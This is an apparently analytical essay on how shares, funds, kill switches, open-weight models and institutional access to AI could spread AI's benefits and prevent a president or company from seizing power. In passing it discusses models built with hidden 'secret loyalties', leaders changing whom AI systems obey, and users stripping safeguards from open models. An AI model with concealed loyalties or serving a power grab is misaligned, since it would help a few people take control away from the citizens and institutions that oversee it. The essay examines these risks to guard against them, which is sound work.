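Russia came closer to giving people capital of their own. From October 1992 its government offered every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and nearly all of the country's 148 million people collected one. They could exchange it for shares in a state company, put it in an investment fund or sell it. The reformers who designed the scheme wanted to create millions of owners quickly, so that no later government could bring back communism.

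Prices rose about 26-fold that year, and many people needed food more than shares in a failing factory. Millions sold their vouchers, often for the price of a few bottles of vodka. Others gave them to investment funds that later collapsed or disappeared. At most companies, managers and workers received most of the shares on favourable terms, and managers often gained control of the workers' shares too. In 1995 the government handed large stakes in oil and metal companies to a few bankers in return for loans.

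The reformers achieved their main aim, since Russia never restored central planning. But ownership didn't stay widely spread, and it gave private owners little protection once Vladimir Putin had consolidated power. In 2003 police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, who had funded opposition parties. The authorities then sent Yukos enormous tax bills, its largest production unit passed to the state oil company Rosneft, and small shareholders lost their money along with Khodorkovsky.

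People would probably stay more interested in AI shares than Russians did in their vouchers, because they could see what the shares were worth. But anyone who had lost their job would still be tempted to sell. A ban on selling would keep ownership spread out, though people who can't sell a share may not feel they really own it.

### Do owners vote differently?

Small shareholders might still protect themselves through elections. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested whether owning financial assets changes how people vote. Before Israel's 2015 election, they recruited about 1,300 likely voters and randomly gave most of them small holdings of Israeli or Palestinian assets, which they were encouraged to trade for up to seven weeks. Those who received assets were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for left-wing parties, which were more supportive of the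 peace process.

Trading seems to have made people more aware of how much conflict could damage the economy, and Jha and Shayo conclude that they weren't simply voting to raise the value of their own assets. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes shareholders would oppose a coup, because the experiment was randomized and even small holdings made a difference.

It is less clear that shareholders would oppose a leader who was good for business. A leader who weakened the courts while promising higher AI profits might appeal to people who owned AI shares. In a related experiment in England, Yotam Margalit and Shayo found that people who invested in shares moved to the right on questions about equality and personal responsibility. Wide ownership could therefore make voters less willing to tax AI companies on behalf of people who had sold their shares or never had any.

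### A bigger prize

These forms of ownership are only as strong as the state that enforces them. A large public fund would also be dangerous because it would give one body half the votes in every major AI company.

Suppose a president values lawful office at 20 and would lose everything after a failed power grab. If a successful power grab is worth 40, the president needs a chance of success above 50 percent to attempt it. If success also brings control of a fund worth another 40, the chance only needs to be above 25 percent.

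That example may overstate the effect, since a president who had seized power could try to seize private companies too. But the fund would make companies easier to seize. To take over a private company, a president would have to give orders that its lawyers and engineers might recognize as illegal and refuse to follow. With half the votes, the president could instead replace directors at the annual meeting, and the new directors could decide whom the company's AI systems obeyed. Each step could look like normal company business, so employees might not recognize the power grab until it was nearly complete.

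A fund could also weaken the protection that comes from having several rival companies. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but that would not restrain commissioners who were already helping a president break the law.

On the other hand, if the public owned nothing, a few founders would keep most of those votes. A commission with half the votes could stop a founder from using a company's AI to seize power, which scattered shareholders probably couldn't do. Public ownership on this scale would make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a president. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which is more likely to try, and the history of self-coups suggests that elected leaders are the more familiar danger.

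### Individual title

Giving shares directly to citizens would reduce what a president could gain by capturing the government. The president would get no shareholder votes at first and would have to take them from millions of people. In the example, if taking them had a 50 percent chance of working, capturing the government would be worth 60 instead of 80, and the president would need a 33 percent chance of capturing it to make the attempt worthwhile.

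Hungary's experience suggests that taking them might not be very hard. In 2010 about three million Hungarians had private pension accounts in their own names. Viktor Orbán's new government, which needed money, announced that anyone who kept an account would stop earning a state pension. About 97 percent gave up their accounts, and the state took over assets worth nearly a tenth of national income. Parliament had just barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget. Orbán won the next election easily.

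The government didn't have to confiscate the accounts by force, because it controlled something people needed more. A ruler who paid most people's income could do the same with AI shares, by offering to continue the payments only to those who signed their shares over. Individual ownership would protect people's shares better if they also had enough money from other sources to refuse.

### Ownership abroad

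Norway's oil fund invests only outside Norway, and it may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any company. Someone who seized power in Norway would gain the fund's money, but the fund would give them no new control over Norwegian businesses. An American fund could also invest only abroad, but it would then have to leave out most of the leading AI companies, because they are American.

Keeping assets with a foreign custodian can also put them out of a ruler's reach. From 2018 the Bank of England refused to hand over more than $1 billion of Venezuelan gold to Nicolás Maduro's government. Foreign custody protects assets like gold better than it would protect an AI company, because a foreign bank could hold the share certificates, but the data centres and most of the staff would remain in the country where the seizure took place.

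Foreign courts can't always help either. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay former Yukos shareholders $50 billion. Russia refused, and the shareholders have spent years trying to seize its property in other countries.

### Spreading the votes

A fund could hold the shares and let each citizen direct an equal part of its votes. This would prevent a captured commission from casting all the votes, but many people wouldn't take part. In American companies, small investors usually vote only about 30 percent of their shares.

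In the earlier example, the founder is left with 41 percent of the votes while the public has 50. If citizens used 30 percent of their votes, they would cast 15 percent of the company's total and lose to the founder even if they all agreed. To win on their own, they would need to use more than 82 percent. This is one reason Trammell and Ho think a democratically run fund might in some ways give citizens more control than individual shares would.

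Citizens might do better to choose among several independent trustees, each voting on behalf of the citizens who picked it. This would require their attention only occasionally, and a ruler would have to capture several organizations instead of one. Trammell and Ho also mention rules that would let minority shareholders veto certain changes. Such a veto could cover any change to whom a company's AI systems obey.

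### Switches

Courts, registers and company votes depend on people following the rules. Trammell and Ho's most extreme option would also give citizens some physical control. Each person would own particular machines, fitted with a device that let the owner redirect, shut down or even destroy them. People could withdraw their machines as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly to illustrate what secure control would mean, and warn that devices able to destroy vital equipment would carry immense risks.

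A single angry owner might cut off computers that a hospital relied on, and a hacker who found a flaw in the switches might shut down thousands of machines at once. Engineers could reduce these dangers by requiring, say, a third of a data centre's owners to agree before it shuts down. But then the owners would have to organize, and a ruler could keep the machines running by threatening or paying enough owners.

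The switches would also have to work against whoever held the machines. A ruler with soldiers at the data centre could order technicians to remove any device attached to the outside, so manufacturers would have to build the switches into the chips. Manufacturers would probably need to update the switches' software to fix faults, and whoever controlled those updates could disable every switch in the country.

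## Would sharing AI itself protect people better than sharing its income?

People could have AI to use for their own purposes instead of switches on someone else's machines. A government can stop a monthly payment, but someone who already has a capable AI model and a computer to run it on can keep using both. That person might start a business, check how a ministry spent its budget or organise a campaign against the minister.

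In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue that people living on a basic income in an automated economy would depend on others not to cut their payments. They argue that the same people could take part in the economy themselves if they had AI tools, reliable electricity and the skills to use them.

In the earlier version of the franchise model, automation leaves each citizen an income of 5.6, while a successful revolt brings each of them 55.6 and a failed one brings nothing. If the elite's machines hold the chance of success down to 5 percent, a revolt is worth 2.8 to each citizen on average, which is less than they already have, so the elite can pay them nothing. If shared AI raised that chance to 30 percent, a revolt would be worth 16.7, and the elite would have to pay each citizen about 11.1 to prevent one.

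Citizens could also rely on that payment if they kept the means to resist. If they could threaten the elite in only one period out of five, the elite would have to offer 39.7 each time, because citizens would expect nothing in between. AI might make threats more frequent by helping millions of people track broken promises and respond together.

All this assumes that AI strengthens citizens more than it strengthens the elite. That depends partly on what people actually receive.

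### What people would get, and who could take it back

| What is shared | What it lets people do | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| An allowance of computing time | Run AI for work, study or politics | The operator closes their account |
| An open-weight model | Use and modify the model without permission | Nobody can recall their copy, but developers can stop releasing better ones |
| A personal AI agent | Delegate work and negotiations | The provider cuts it off or changes whom it serves, unless they run it themselves |
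| A publicly run AI service | Use AI without depending on a company | The government changes its budget, rules or managers |
| Access for courts, legislatures and rival agencies | Have independent bodies inspect powerful AI and detect abuses | A company or president withdraws access, perhaps illegally |

Huang and Manning suggest treating computing power as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen and organisation. They acknowledge that this would require a lot of international coordination because countries are competing for scarce chips. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* similarly suggests that countries pool their computing power.

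Such an allowance is close to a payment in kind. Whoever runs the data centre could close an opponent's account as easily as stop their dividend, and might also see what they were using the AI for. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide a user's data from the operator, could prevent the spying, but the operator could still turn the service off.

A public AI service would protect people from a company that wanted to cut them off, but not from the government that ran the service. Several independent public bodies would be safer. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model that anyone can download. A new government could stop funding later versions, but people who already had copies could keep them.

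### Can people own AI that is good enough?

Developers of open-weight models publish their trained models' files for anyone to download. On average, the best open models have recently been only a few months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared them on an index that combines many tests and found an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, the estimated lag was three months.

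The gap is wider for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

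Even so, open models are now good enough for a lot of serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models.

A lag of a few months matters more when AI is improving faster. If the leading model's abilities doubled every year, a model four months behind would have 79 percent of them. If they doubled every month, it would have about 6 percent. Davidson and colleagues expect progress to become much faster once AI can do AI research, and they warn that companies may use their strongest systems internally before anyone else gets access. An open model might then be useful to a small business but little help against the company with the best AI.

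People also need hardware to run the model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls Kimi K3 by far the largest open-weight model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. At half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of a top consumer graphics card (32 gigabytes). Few households could run it at a useful speed, but a university, a trade union or a town could if it had several hundred thousand dollars to spend on servers.

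Owning the hardware usually costs more than renting it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explain that providers pool requests from many users to keep expensive chips busy, which keeps prices low. They hope that graphics processors will eventually become cheap enough for every home to have one, as happened with computers. Smaller models already run on ordinary laptops, but people who rely on them accept weaker AI in return for independence.

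For now, a few companies own most of the computing power. In early 2025, private companies owned about 80 percent of the capacity of known AI supercomputers, up from 40 percent in 2019. About three quarters of the total capacity was in the United States. So although anyone can copy an open model, a large company can run millions of copies at once while most people can run one or none.

Drago and Laine describe a similar difference between bronze and iron, drawing on work by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior elite could afford bronze weapons, and this elite dominated the battlefield. Once people learned to work iron, states could arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

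Model files are more like iron, because copying them costs almost nothing, but advanced chips are more like bronze. Iron weapons also needed people to carry them, so a ruler who wanted a larger army had to arm more people. A ruler with autonomous weapons would only need more machines.

### Would people still earn anything with it?

Drago and Laine propose to "avert, diffuse, democratize": reduce AI's dangers by technical means, spread the technology widely, and make institutions more responsive to the public. They doubt that better institutions would last on their own, so they want technology that keeps people useful for as long as possible. Examples include tools that help workers direct AI, and models that a small firm can adapt using its own knowledge.

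They hope this period will give many people time to acquire wealth, data and a share of the AI economy, which they call "owned rather than borrowed power". In 2025 they expected the period to last at least a few years, partly because AI was still bad at long, vaguely defined tasks. It may be shorter than they hoped, because AI has already taken over so much programming.

For the longer run, they imagine an economy of personal agents, each trained to understand one person's judgement and taste and to work on that person's behalf. The government would tax the person's income. Colin Raffel also wants models built around individual users, but he doubts that running an ordinary AI model on their own computer would save a worker's job. If an AI worker could do the job cheaply, the employer would have little reason to keep a person who had AI help.

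Competition would also make it hard to earn a living from an agent that everyone else had too. Suppose an agent can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping with $1 of computing. Once anyone can offer the same service, its price will fall towards $1, and a person who rents the computing will keep almost nothing, while the owner of the chips will still collect the rent. An agent could earn more if it had something others lacked, such as a farmer's knowledge of a particular valley, but only until another company's AI could learn the same thing.

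People who want an income from AI may need to own computing power as well as have access to a model. Shares in a data centre would provide that income more cheaply than a machine at home, but they wouldn't let a shareholder run a model that the company had banned.

Huang and Manning want governments to spread tools, skills and ownership before wealth becomes too concentrated, because its owners might then be able to avoid taxes. They point to the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education and loans for homes and businesses. The bill helped create a large middle class, but local officials and banks ran much of the programme and shut out many Black veterans. The education was valuable because employers wanted educated workers, so under full automation a similar programme would help people only if they could use what they learned to direct AI for themselves.

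Under the Windfall Clause's example schedule, a company with profits equal to 10 percent of world output would give away 1.81 percent of world output, or about 18 percent of its profits. The Collective Intelligence Project, in arguing against waiting, wrongly puts the share at only about 1.81 percent of profits. Its main objection still holds, since a company that powerful could probably break the agreement anyway.

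### Giving a legislature the same AI as the president

Davidson and colleagues focus more on preventing a few leaders from having AI that nobody else can match than on how people would earn a living. They propose sharing advanced capabilities with auditors, government AI safety institutes, and the executive and legislative branches. They would also share AI that is good at strategy with every political party and with foreign governments.

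A legislative committee with such a system could search thousands of military contracts for signs that someone was building a private force. Before voting on an emergency law, the committee could also work out how a president might abuse it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems should themselves alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup.

To look for secret loyalties, auditors would need more than a chat window. They would have to study a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code that produced it. If several developers had equally capable systems, each could help check the others' work. If a single project led the field, the auditors might have to rely on AI built by the people they were investigating.

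This kind of access is hard to revoke quietly, because the institutions that lost it could complain in public. Contracts could also let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. But a president who was already defying the courts might order a company to cut off the legislature. If the legislature kept its own copy of the AI on its own computers, it would be harder to cut off, but thieves and foreign spies would have another place to steal the AI from.

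Inspection helps only if someone can act on the findings. Drago and Laine want faster courts and legislatures, because an executive with advanced AI could act before either had responded. A Canadian court took almost two years to rule against the use of emergency powers. In that time, a president with obedient AI systems could replace much of the civil service.

### Who has gained more from AI so far?

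Governments and their critics can both use AI, but they may not benefit equally. In *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) find in statistical tests that advances in AI and other information technology held back democracy in many countries over the previous ten years. They explain this with a mathematical model in which rulers benefit more because they are more likely to have access to large administrative databases, which make AI more useful. The model predicts that better technology will help rulers control civil society in dictatorships and fragile democracies.

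Giving a government and its opponents the same AI might not be enough to protect people. Suppose the government has a strength of 60 and its opponents 40, and each side's chance of winning a confrontation equals its share of the total. AI increases the opponents' strength by half, to 60, but doubles the government's, to 120, because the government can combine it with tax, health and police records. The opponents are stronger than before, but their chance of winning has fallen from 40 to 33 percent.

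If Chu and colleagues are right about the cause, laws that prevent a government from combining its records might protect people as much as access to AI would. Publishing more data about the government would also help journalists and opposition parties use their own AI more effectively.

Their results don't isolate the effect of AI, because they studied AI together with other information technology. Much of that decade also came before ordinary people had access to capable chatbots. In *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, Chehoudi looked specifically at AI development in 72 countries from 2010 to 2023 and also found that more AI development went with less democracy. The study looks at changes within countries, but it can't rule out that governments already becoming more authoritarian invested more in AI.

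There is some evidence that governments buy AI to control their people, such as Chinese purchases of facial-recognition technology after local unrest. Beraja and colleagues argue that this demand also helps companies develop products for other uses. A government can therefore strengthen its AI industry by buying tools of control, while protesters have no comparable budget.

Rulers also face difficulties. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) describes research on a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". People who fear punishment hide what they think, so the data a government collects becomes less informative, and AI trained on it performs worse. This should make it harder to predict who will join the opposition, but it would do less to hinder facial recognition.

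Cheap AI can also help people with little money challenge those in power. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI’s Democracy Problem* (2026) gives the example of a candidate who can't afford advertisements or a large campaign staff. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* argues that AI's effects depend on how strong a country's institutions and civil society already are, and notes that heavy surveillance has not ended protest. On this view, widely available AI would help most where people can still campaign, publish and vote.

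### What if powerful AI is too dangerous to share?

AI that helped people resist a dictator could also help a terrorist attack a hospital's computers or design a virus. Open-weight models make this problem especially hard, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. A ruler therefore couldn't take the AI away, but a democratic government couldn't correct a mistake either.

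The number of people with access matters greatly when a single misuse could be catastrophic. If 5 billion people had a dangerous ability and one in a billion tried to use it for mass murder each year, there would be five attempts annually. If only 200 vetted organisations had it, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of misusing it or losing control of it, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 2 percent a year.

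Davidson and colleagues therefore propose different rules for different abilities:

- Most abilities, including strategic planning, should normally be widely available.
- Cyber capabilities should go first to the people who protect critical systems, under supervision from several bodies.
- AI that can do AI research should be available to a developer's employees and outside auditors, so that leaders can't secretly use it to build in loyalties.
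- Military capabilities should not spread widely, but several government bodies should oversee them.

They consider sole access by one person or organisation especially dangerous. Giving nobody access would prevent this only if nobody could get around the safeguards. If one person did, that person would have no rivals with similar AI.

Drago and Laine would spread AI more widely, but they want defences in place first. They call for government programmes on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. These would pay for things like monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Companies that make DNA would also have to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. No single defence would stop every attack, but an attacker would have to get past all of them.

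They argue that failing to prepare would also concentrate power. After an AI-assisted attack that killed many people, voters might accept controls they would reject today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described an extreme version, in which everyone wears cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone who tries to cause a catastrophe. A ruler who controlled such a system could easily suppress the opposition.

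The present lag between open and closed models gives defenders some time. If closed models can find a new kind of software flaw 6 or 7 months before open ones can, banks and power companies can use that time to find and repair it in their own systems. But many hospitals and local governments take years to replace old software, so they might still be vulnerable when attackers can download an equally capable model. Defences against engineered diseases could take even longer, because they require installing equipment in buildings.

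Restricting military AI would also leave the public with much weaker tools than the state. People could resist by using their own AI to organise, investigate and persuade, which could be very effective while soldiers and officials could still refuse orders. Against an automated army, they would need the support of some of the institutions that controlled its weapons.
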